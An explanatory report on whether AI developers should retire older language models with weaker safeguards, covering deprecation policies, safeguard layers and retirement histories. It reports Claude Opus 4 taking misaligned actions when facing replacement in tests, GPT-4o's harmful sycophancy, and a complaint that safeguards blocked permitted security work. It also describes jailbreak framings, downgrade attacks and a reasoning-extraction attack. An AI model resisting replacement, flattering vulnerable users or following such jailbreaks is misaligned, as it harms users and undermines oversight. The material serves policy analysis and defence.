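# Retiring Older AI Models Because Their Safeguards Are Weaker

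## What a legacy model is and where its safeguards sit

Companies that sell access to large language models (the programs behind chatbots) usually keep several generations running at once. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release new models every few months and leave the older ones available for a year or more because customers have built products on them. Both companies describe the newer models as safer, which gives someone who wants help writing malware a reason to pick an older one. Some people argue that developers should withdraw old models for that reason alone. The strength of this argument depends largely on where a model's protections sit, because some are built into the model and become outdated with it, while others are separate and the developer can replace them at any time.

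### The stages of a model's life

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sorts the company's models into four states. An active model has full support. A legacy model no longer receives updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and set a retirement date. A retired model is no longer available, and requests to it return an error. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models.

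OpenAI classifies its models as active, deprecated or "shutdown", its word for retired. It also used to have a "legacy" state, which in the August 2026 version of its *Deprecations* covered models that no longer receive updates and that customers should expect to lose at some point. Now an OpenAI model two generations behind counts as active until the company announces its retirement. Anthropic still defines "legacy", but its status table currently lists no models in that state. The term "legacy model" is therefore now mostly an informal description of an older model that people can still use and that no longer receives updates, whether or not it has an end date.

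OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to shorten these periods if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

Retirement is also not always final. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make those models publicly available again at some point. Two of the cloud services that resell Claude, Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version on Google Cloud, set their own retirement schedules, so a model can remain available there after Anthropic has retired it from its own service.

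A company can remove a model from its consumer app without removing it from its API (application programming interface), the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The address that receives those requests is called an endpoint. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o, a popular model from 2024, would leave ChatGPT the following month, with no change in the API. As *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains, newer models continued the conversations people had been having with GPT-4o. The last dated GPT-4o text models stay in the API until January 2027, eleven months after the model left the app. A headline saying that a company has retired a model may therefore refer only to the app, and a person with a developer account may still have access.

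### Why nobody patches an old model

A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights that customers can call by name. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and to release any improved version under a new one. OpenAI's product page *GPT-5* also offers snapshots as a way to keep "performance and behavior" consistent.

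Customers want a model version that stays the same. A firm that has spent two months checking how a model reads its invoices doesn't want the model to start reading them differently. People who prefer the newest version can use a name that the developer updates to point to it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company regularly repoints one such name, "chat-latest", to whatever model ChatGPT is using, but recommends its named models for production work.

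The comparison with ordinary software therefore breaks down. A company that finds a hole in its word processor sends out a fix, and the installed copy becomes safer under the same name. A developer that finds a hole in a model's behaviour can train a better model, but the better model is a different product, and customers who stay on the old snapshot stay with the hole. (The obstacle is a promise and not a technical limit. Anthropic could load different weights behind an old name tonight. It would be breaking the thing its customers chose the snapshot for.)

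The promise covers the weights and settings, though, and not everything around them. Anthropic says the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next word) can change while the weights stay the same, and that such changes sometimes alter behaviour slightly. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug affecting two of its GPT-6 models without changing their names, and advised customers with image inputs to rerun their tests. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced that text from three models already on sale carries the company's watermark. Such changes may also explain some developers' complaints. In *Model comparison pages*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer calls the consistency claim untrue and complains of nearly two years of "stealth changes" to versioned models. The complaint is unverified, but changes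 to the surrounding components would produce the same experience.

### The layers, from the inside out

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use of a model. Developers use several together so that if one misses a harmful request, another can still stop or detect it.

The innermost layer is the trained refusal, a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safety staff work with the people who train Claude so that it learns to refuse to help with dangerous illegal activity and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. When testing reveals a gap, they can adjust the reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. This helps the next model but not a snapshot already on sale, whose refusals don't change after training ends.

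This matters because of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A user might put the request in a story, claim to be running an authorised test, or split the request into a dozen steps that each look innocent. People keep inventing new jailbreaks. A developer can train its next model to resist the known ones, but the old snapshot still relies on whatever its training covered.

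The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. A developer can improve it in an afternoon by editing text, without touching the weights. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* recorded an update to the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant that made its default personality more conversational. A developer can tighten safety instructions the same way. But Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company's updates apply to its own web, desktop and mobile apps and not to the API, where customers write their own instructions or none. Old models tend to leave the app first and stay in the API, where the developer's system prompt no longer protects them. A system prompt also works only as far as the model follows it, so a model that is easy to jailbreak may disregard its system prompt too.

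Misuse classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. Anthropic runs several at once, each watching for one kind of harm. When a classifier detects harm, the system can stop the response, but Anthropic reserves this for a narrow set of cases. More often, the system adds instructions to the prompt that steer the model away from, for instance, writing spam. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage system for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers flag any content related to these topics, and are set to flag too much rather than too little. A slower reasoning model then compares the flagged content with a written policy. Because the slower model reads the policy each time, OpenAI can change the rules in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

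Screening classifiers are the layer of safeguards that a developer can most readily improve without changing the model, and in principle a classifier written this month can screen a model from two years ago. Screening takes computing power, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of the total in some recent launches. Developers also don't always extend new protections to older models. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Safety checks* introduced its API screening under the heading "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward". The added protections in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* apply only to API models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber risk, the upper levels of its risk scale. These limits make some sense because older models are usually less capable and so need less protection. OpenAI does not state in either document what screens requests to earlier models.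 Other screening may exist, but an old endpoint may not have the same classifiers as a new one.

Customers can also add their own screening. Since June 2026, OpenAI has offered moderation scores for inputs and outputs alongside a model's ordinary responses. The scores are useful to a business worried about its own users, but not against a misuser who holds the developer account, because he won't turn them on.

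The outermost layer is account monitoring, which can detect patterns that no single message would reveal and can lead to warnings and bans. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then studies an account's summaries together, which helps it find activity such as automated influence campaigns. Under the current version of OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. Businesses can attach a code for the end user to each request, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the firm's other customers. Anthropic launched a similar system in October 2026.

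None of this requires any change to the model, and a ban on a whole account protects old and new models alike. However, the penalty OpenAI describes in that procedure is the loss of GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether the organisation keeps its older models. In more serious cases, OpenAI may block the account entirely. Monitoring also depends on having past traffic to review, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of theirs. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for its newest Fable and Mythos models, with exceptions only by special permission. For models without such a rule, investigators have less evidence about customers with these agreements.

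An old model's protection can fall behind for two reasons. The developer has promised not to change the weights, so the model's refusals cannot improve. The outer layers improve only if the developer does the work of connecting the current versions to an endpoint it wants customers to leave.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products has built a help assistant on a two-year-old snapshot, and a customer asks whether she can use bleach and a vinegar spray on the same tiles. The shop's software adds its system prompt ("answer questions about our products, briefly") and a code that stands for this customer, then sends everything to the model's endpoint. Assume the developer has connected every layer. A fast classifier flags the question because it involves chemicals and passes it to a slower one, which classifies it as an ordinary safety question and lets it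 through. She might notice a short wait; OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns users of such delays in those two fields. The question doesn't trigger the model's trained refusals, so the model answers that she should rinse the tiles between products, because the two together give off a poisonous gas. A classifier checks the answer on its way out, and the system adds an unremarkable entry to the account's record.

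In a system built on a two-year-old model, only the step where the model refuses or writes an answer has to be that old. The classifiers and monitoring can be newer. If the model handles a request badly, safety depends on whether they are in place and how well they work.

Most of the safeguards are absent when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its files. OpenAI publishes some open-weight models under a licence that lets anyone modify and deploy them freely. The trained refusals come with the files, but a person who runs the model on their own computer faces only the classifiers they choose to install and has no account that can be banned. The developer also can't retire copies that people have already downloaded.

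How much weaker safeguards matter depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm compared with what they could do without it. A model that repeats what is already in a library book gives little uplift, while one that finds the mistake in a would-be attacker's plan might give a lot. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs uplift tests with government bodies and private firms for high-risk fields such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. A related concept is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond the tools already available. For an old model, those tools include newer models and models that are free to download.

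People disagree about whether a developer should withdraw an older model because its safeguards are weaker than its successor's, even while customers still want it. Those in favour argue that misusers will look for the easiest model to exploit, and that a company that has built better protections shouldn't keep selling a way around them. Businesses and individual users answer that they have built work and habits around particular models, and researchers that they can't repeat or compare experiments on a model that no longer runs. Anthropic concedes both drawbacks and adds that retirement brings its own safety risks, as well as risks to the models' welfare, if they have any. Others say developers should keep the old models and put current classifiers in front of them. Still others doubt that withdrawal would achieve much because they expect displacement, meaning that misusers shut out of one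 tool would move to another, quite possibly an open-weight model with no outer layers of safeguards.

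## Which models have been retired, and the reasons given

Developers withdraw old models routinely. By December 2026, Anthropic had retired every Claude model from before October 2025, and OpenAI had retired, or set an end date for, most of the language models it released before 2026. The withdrawals so far, and what the companies said at the time, give some idea of the extent to which weaker safeguards influenced those decisions.

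### What has gone, and when

The table lists the main retirements of language models from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs. The dates come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Google's *Gemini deprecations*. "Notice" is the number of days between the announcement and the shutdown.

| Developer | Models | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Codex (models for writing code) | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
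| OpenAI | GPT-3 family | 4 January 2024 | 182 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 14 July 2025 | 91 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 26 March 2026 | 181 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o4-mini, first GPT-4o snapshot | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, o3 | due 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI | Remaining GPT-4o text snapshots, GPT-4.1 | due 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
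| Anthropic | Claude 1, Claude Instant | 6 November 2024 | 63 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 2.1, Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | 181 days |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.5 (two versions) | 28 October 2025 | 76 days |
| Anthropic | Opus 3 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days |
| Anthropic | Haiku 3.5 | 19 February 2026 | 62 days |
| Anthropic | Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 60 days |
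| Anthropic | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 | due 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro preview | 9 March 2026 | not listed |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | 1 June 2026 | not listed |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 16 October 2026 at the earliest | not listed |

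(The models whose names begin with "o" are OpenAI's early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.)

Most of these shutdowns have clearly happened. Anthropic marks every model in its rows as retired except Opus 4.5, and by August 2026 OpenAI had listed its retirements up to that July under past deprecations. The October shutdowns are a little less certain. OpenAI listed those models as upcoming shutdowns in August and had removed them from the list by mid-November, which suggests it switched them off on time. The November list still included GPT-5 and o3, with a shutdown date of 11 December. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist for small organisations compiled from the vendors' own pages in late November, gives the same January dates for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

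A listed shutdown date isn't always final. OpenAI's history lists the main Codex model twice, first as shut down in March 2023 and then as due to shut down in January 2024. Researchers had objected to losing it, and the second date suggests that it survived in some form for another nine months. One preview version of GPT-4 is listed both as shut down in March 2026 and as due to shut down that October. In August, OpenAI listed a speech model as already shut down, but the November list showed it as still working, with a new shutdown date in January. These may be clerical errors, but sending an old model a request is a more reliable way to find out whether it is still open to misuse than checking the list.

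Google's dates are less firm because the company describes them as the earliest on which it might retire a model. It last updated the table on 1 June 2026, the same date it gives for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Gemini 2.5 models seem to have remained available after their October date, since Google announced upcoming deprecations on 1 December 2026 along with automatic routing for Gemini 2.5 models, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, which collects companies' release notes.

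OpenAI has sometimes closed a model to new users well before shutting it down, an option that rarely comes up in debates about retiring old models. From 17 June 2024, only existing users could call GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepted longer documents, and the model then ran for almost another year. OpenAI gave no safety reason for the restriction, but it would have blocked a misuser opening a new account just as retirement would, while firms that had built on the model kept access until the final date.

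### How long a model lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic put a date in the names of their snapshots, and Google publishes release dates, so the age of a model at its retirement is easy to work out. (For the first two companies the date in the name may be slightly earlier than the public launch.)

| Model | Date | Shutdown | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
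| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (due) | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |

The models from 2025 are lasting less than half as long as GPT-4 did. Preview versions can be retired much sooner, and Google replaced the Gemini 3 Pro preview in under four months. Anthropic now sets an earliest retirement date for each active model. For Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, that date is 9 June 2027. The date for Haiku 4.5 passed in October 2026, but the model was still active in December.

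For misuse, a model's total age matters less than how long it stays on sale after its successor arrives. Opus 4.1 remained available for about nine months after the date on Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 will have remained available for about thirteen months after the date on GPT-5.1. If a new model is harder to misuse than the one before it, API customers have had most of a year in which they could choose the model that was easier to misuse.

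Models leave consumer apps sooner than they leave APIs. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its snapshot date, but it stays in the API until April 2027. GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, also with no change in the API.

Anthropic's notice periods have also become shorter. The company gave users of Claude 2 and Opus 3 about six months' notice, but every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days, at or near its promised minimum. OpenAI has mostly kept to six months for its main models, with one recent exception related to safety.

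### The reasons the companies give

OpenAI and Anthropic introduce their lists of retirements with nearly the same sentence. OpenAI retires older models "as we launch safer and more capable models", and Anthropic does so "as safer and more capable models launch". Both companies are describing when they retire old models, without stating that any particular model is being retired because it was unsafe.

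The more specific reasons companies give concern running the service. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire a group of older models "with declining usage", and said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. "Reliability" here most naturally means keeping the service running, which is simpler with fewer models to host. OpenAI repeated the reliability and model-choice reasons in April 2026 for the batch that included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1. OpenAI's entries for Codex, the GPT-3 family, GPT-4.5 preview, and the GPT-5 and o3 batch list dates and replacements but no particular reason. Google's table lists no reasons.

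Anthropic is more direct about cost and computing capacity. On its deprecation page, it says it retires models because it needs capacity for new releases. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it adds that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow "roughly linearly with the number of models we serve".

Falling use and scarce capacity turn up together because an old model whose customers have mostly left still occupies hardware that a new model could be using. A model can answer only if its weights are loaded in the memory of specialised chips, and a machine loaded with Opus 4 can't answer a request for Opus 4.1. Each model a company offers therefore needs its own machines, with some to spare for busy hours, even when few customers use it. On Anthropic's account, a company that offers ten models pays about twice as much to keep them available as one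 that offers five. Anthropic publishes no figures, so outsiders can't check how quickly the cost rises with each added model.

Price is probably a reason too, although OpenAI doesn't mention it in these notices. The company recommends a small model, GPT-6 Luna, as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that Luna costs less per token (the word fragments OpenAI bills for) than any of the four. But Luna reasons by default, which can push the bill back up.

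All of these reasons would apply to an old model with perfect safeguards. Anthropic's account of retirement mainly discusses safety as a risk of retiring models, because they may misbehave to avoid being replaced. In fictional test scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it argued for its continued existence, mostly by ethical means, but took what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned actions when the scenario left it no other option. Partly in response, Anthropic preserves the old weights and has promised to interview each model before retiring it.

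### Whether anyone has retired a model for weak safeguards

No entry on the deprecation pages of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gives weaker safeguards as the reason for retiring an older language model. For Google, this finding covers only a table of dates, not the release notes where the company makes its announcements. It also does not cover xAI, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft or Amazon, which may have said something different.

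OpenAI's notice periods have an exception for safety or compliance, which leaves it room to retire a model because its safeguards are weaker. In August 2026 the company also promised to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" if it used the exception. By November it had removed that promise from the page but kept the exception. No entry in OpenAI's retirement history cites the exception.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API in three months, half the minimum notice in its own policy. A developer on OpenAI's forum started a thread complaining that the shutdown came "without required notice". The policy allows a shorter period only for a safety or compliance concern, but the entry gives no reason, as Digital Matters observed. Either OpenAI had such a concern and didn't disclose it, or it broke its own policy for an ordinary reason such as capacity.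 The second seems more likely, because the batch includes GPT-4.1 and both "mini" models, which have nothing like GPT-4o's reputation for harm, and three months is a slow response to a safety problem.

GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026 is nevertheless the closest thing to a real case. OpenAI said publicly that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models now had the warmth people liked in it, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. The announcement doesn't mention weaker safeguards, and it mentions refusals only where OpenAI promises fewer unnecessary ones. When Fortune (2026) asked for comment, a spokesperson pointed to that announcement.

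OpenAI's private reasoning seems to have been broader. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, cites people briefed on the decision who said that OpenAI officials wanted to drop GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. By then the company faced 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being.

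The Journal's anonymous sources called the difficulty one part of the decision, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* makes the stronger claim that it "played a central role". OpenAI may also have given a reason publicly. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o, Citing Safety Risks*, a short news digest, reports that Fidji Simo of OpenAI said newer models have guardrails designed to discourage unhealthy attachment. If she offered that as a reason for the retirement, she was citing the newer models' better safeguards, which is very close to citing weaker ones in GPT-4o.

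Even then, it would be a different problem from the one this debate is mostly about. The harm came from GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with people, and the people at risk were those talking to it, with no jailbreak needed. Someone who wants help with malware, by contrast, is trying to get past the safeguards, and the victims are other people. OpenAI's handling of the API fits this distinction. Removing the model from the chat app deals with most of the danger if the concern is lonely people growing dependent on a chatbot, but leaving it in the API for another eleven months makes little sense if the concern is misuse.

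Developers' failure to cite weak safeguards as a reason for retirement is only weak evidence about their motives. A company that said it was retiring a model because it was easy to misuse would be telling misusers which model to try while it remained available for another two to six months. The statement would also help anyone suing over what the model had already done. So a developer could care a good deal about weak safeguards in older models and still give reliability and capacity as its reasons.

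The companies' actions suggest that cost and attention drive the retirement schedule and that any gain in safety is a side effect, with GPT-4o in ChatGPT as a partial exception. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 preview in July 2025 but kept GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, until October 2026. If newer models are safer, as the company maintains, a policy of removing the weakest safeguards first would have retired GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Both companies may also let customers use some models after retirement, and Anthropic has already kept Opus 3 available in a limited way, which would be unlikely if the models had been retired for being dangerous.

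### New releases pulled over safety

Developers do withdraw models over safety, sometimes within days. In the two best-known cases, though, the trouble was with something new.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter people absurdly. Users on social media competed to see what it would praise. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them. The article attributes the flattery to lapses in quality control during the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the update and restored a version from March.

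In this case the older version was safer, and restoring it was a partial remedy, although GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the rollback, according to the Journal's report. A policy of prompt retirement would have to allow for such rollbacks, because a developer needs an older version to go back to when a new release turns out badly.

In the second case, a government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that immediately barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched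 both models off for everyone. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the events that preceded the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order came after the government learned of the researchers' report.

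This withdrawal was about safeguards, but the model was only three days old and, by Anthropic's account, had the strongest protections the company had ever launched. The order did not cover any of Anthropic's other models. Yet when Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. This particular jailbreak therefore added almost no risk, because anyone could have got the same result from a model already on sale.

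Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, since it was arguing for its product's return. But it names the models it tested, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, so others with access to them and to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The finding concerns only one technique, and Anthropic says the full abilities of Mythos 5 go well beyond those of earlier models, which is why the company guards them so heavily in Fable 5.

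The fix was a new classifier, trained in about two weeks, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day under the same name. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system now sends it to Opus 4.8, an older model that could find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested it.

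## The case for retiring models with weaker safeguards

Anthropic presumably redirects blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model because a less capable model can do less damage with them. People who want old models withdrawn worry that the older model is more dangerous because it is easier to jailbreak. Whether the older model is more dangerous depends on the model and the harm, and much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure.

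### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. A misuser can choose among all the models on offer, and will tend to choose whichever is easiest to misuse.
2. Older models are easier to jailbreak than newer ones.
3. Some older models are still capable enough to help with serious harms.
4. A misuser who loses access to an old model has no equally good substitute.
5. No cheaper measure would prevent as much harm.

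Therefore, developers can reduce harm by withdrawing older models, and withdrawal is the best way to do it.

The first four premises are factual. Researchers can try the same jailbreaks on old and new models, test the old models' knowledge, and compare them with models that are free to download. It is harder to find out how misusers choose between models, because only the developers see the traffic. The fifth premise is partly factual too, since a developer can measure how well a current classifier screens an old model. But what counts as "cheaper" depends on how much weight one gives to the customers who would lose the model. Someone could accept all five premises and still oppose retirement because they think businesses and researchers would lose more than the public would gain.

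The premises about jailbreaks, capability and substitutes also depend on one another. Suppose a misuser's expected uplift from a model is *p* × *u*, where *p* is the chance that the model complies and *u* is the uplift if it does. Withdrawing the old model then reduces the misuser's expected uplift by the difference between the old model's *p* × *u* and that of the best remaining option.

In a hypothetical example, an old model complies with a misuser's requests 60% of the time and gives 5 units of uplift when it does, so its expected uplift is 3 units. The newest model could give 20 units but complies only 5% of the time, so its expected uplift is 1 unit. An open-weight model always complies but gives only 2 units. The misuser picks the old model, and withdrawing it reduces his expected uplift from 3 units to 2. If the open-weight model gave 3 units, withdrawing the old model would not reduce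 his expected uplift.

The same numbers show why the argument appeals to people who care about safeguards. If the developer works hard and cuts the newest model's compliance from 5% to 1%, this misuser still gets 3 units from the old one. The new safeguards make no difference to him until the old model goes. (The sum is crude, since a misuser can keep retrying until something works or the developer bans his account.)

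### What supporters of the argument say

Airia, a software vendor, makes the fullest case in a blog post on deprecated models. Developers keep finding new jailbreaks and defending their supported models against them, but a jailbreak that works on a deprecated model continues to work. As a result, Airia writes, the old model's security "actively degrades relative to the evolving threat landscape".

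Airia compares supported models, which get fixes, with deprecated ones, which don't. It is right that safeguards weaken as models age, but even a fully supported snapshot has fixed weights, so its trained refusals start to fall behind on the day it is released. Deprecation makes a difference only if the developer stops updating the classifiers and monitoring around the model.

Airia also describes a risk to businesses that connect a model to other software, for example to look up orders or send emails. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as an incoming message. The attacker has to target the old model the business chose, because he wants the business's data and only the business's own system can reach it. The usual objection that misusers can switch to an open-weight model therefore doesn't apply. Moving the business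 to a model that resists these attacks better would protect it. But the business is best placed to decide whether to move, so this is more a reason to warn customers than to force them to switch.

"Safety isn't backdated on earlier models", Mcmurchie (2026) writes in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He expects Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to be trivial to jailbreak in 2035, when some of its capabilities, such as anything biological, will be as deadly as they are now.

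The biological example matters because some harmful knowledge stays useful longer than other kinds. If an old model can describe a hole in a 2024 web server, its help loses value as the servers' owners install the fix. The human body can't be patched this way, so instructions for spreading a disease could remain useful for decades. On this view, the case for retirement gets stronger as more capable models grow old. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been easy to jailbreak, but it could give only limited help. A model as capable as Fable 5.2 could give more dangerous help if its safeguards were ten years old.

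Mcmurchie's evidence is thin. He noticed how easy old models were to jailbreak while "playing about" with them, and he describes his list of possible disasters, which includes an attack on a country's air traffic control, as reckless guessing. His scenario also depends on someone having access to Fable 5.2 in 2035. At the current rate, Anthropic would have retired it years earlier, although it may one day bring old models back. If it does, his argument is a good reason to add new safeguards first.

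His main concern, though, is with models that nobody can withdraw. He notes that the model needn't be Fable 5.2 itself, because an open equivalent may appear within a year. He argues that later improvements may not undo the spread of dangerous capabilities that developers have already released. His argument supports the premises about jailbreaks and lasting danger but undermines the one about substitutes, so it is a better case for caution before a release than for retirement after it.

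### The comparison with old security protocols

Computer security offers a precedent for switching off old technology that still works. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a protocol, a set of rules for encrypting what they send each other. Browsers that failed to connect with a new protocol used to try again with an older one, so that people could still reach old websites. In 2014, researchers at Google described an attack called POODLE that exploited this fallback. An attacker who controlled the network, in a café for example, could make the newer connections fail until the browser used SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996. A flaw in SSL 3.0 then let the attacker work out, one byte at a time, the cookie that kept the user logged in. The newer protocols didn't have this flaw, but a browser that supported them was still vulnerable if it also accepted SSL 3.0. Browser makers soon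 switched SSL 3.0 off.

Security engineers call this a downgrade attack. AATMF's *Version Downgrade Attacks*, an entry in an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, applies the idea to language models. Developers keep several versions running for compatibility and treat the choice between them as only a matter of quality, but "older model versions have weaker safety alignment". AATMF rates the risk as medium and recommends "aggressive version deprecation". It also suggests an alert whenever someone requests an older version by name, because legitimate users typically use the latest. The alert would work poorly on a commercial API, because every firm that has built a product on a snapshot requests an older version by name thousands of times a day, and a misuser's requests would be hard to tell apart from theirs.

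The comparison also fails in a more important way, because people who misuse an old model choose it themselves. In the POODLE attack, the attacker forced victims onto SSL 3.0 when they would have preferred a newer protocol. Disabling SSL 3.0 therefore protected people from a weakness they hadn't chosen, whereas retiring a model takes a tool away from someone who wants it.

The cookie that the attacker in the café wanted travelled only between that browser and that website, so once both refused SSL 3.0, the attacker could no longer get it that way. Model misuse is also different in this respect, because someone who wants working malware doesn't need to get it from any particular company. Most people never noticed that their browser had dropped SSL 3.0, because the newer protocols delivered the same web pages. Replacing a model disrupts customers more, because the new one gives different answers.

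The comparison holds well in at least one case. In August 2026, the software developer Willison described the paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the full reasoning that their models produce before answering, but send it to the customer in encrypted form so that the customer's software can return it later in the conversation. The researchers sent a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, then jailbroke the weaker model to make it reveal that reasoning in plain text.

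This is a downgrade attack because the weaker model exposed encrypted reasoning that the stronger one protected. An open-weight model couldn't have been used instead because it couldn't decrypt the text. Retiring the weaker model would have stopped this version of the attack, but so would refusing to accept one model's encrypted reasoning in a request to another, which seems much simpler. The weaker model also needn't be old. Developers sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and a policy based on age would miss a new model that was easy to jailbreak.

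AI developers sometimes suggest switching to an older model. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in his own product. Claude found one that needed only a one-line fix, and he agreed to it, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He complains that when this happens, Claude directs him to an older model that "*still* will try to stop you". This is one angry man's account, but if he is right, the older model was more permissive, though it still had safeguards. He adds that criminals don't have this problem because they use open-weight models altered to remove refusals.

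### When the person harmed is the user

The argument so far concerns people who seek harmful help. The lawsuits over GPT-4o are mostly about harm to its users, so they raise a different question about retirement.

The best-known case began in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both product liability and negligence law. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025), they allege that GPT-4o remembered past conversations, imitated empathy and flattered its users, and that OpenAI knew these features would endanger vulnerable people without safeguards. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they also accuse Altman of making proper safety testing impossible by bringing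 the launch forward to compete with Google.

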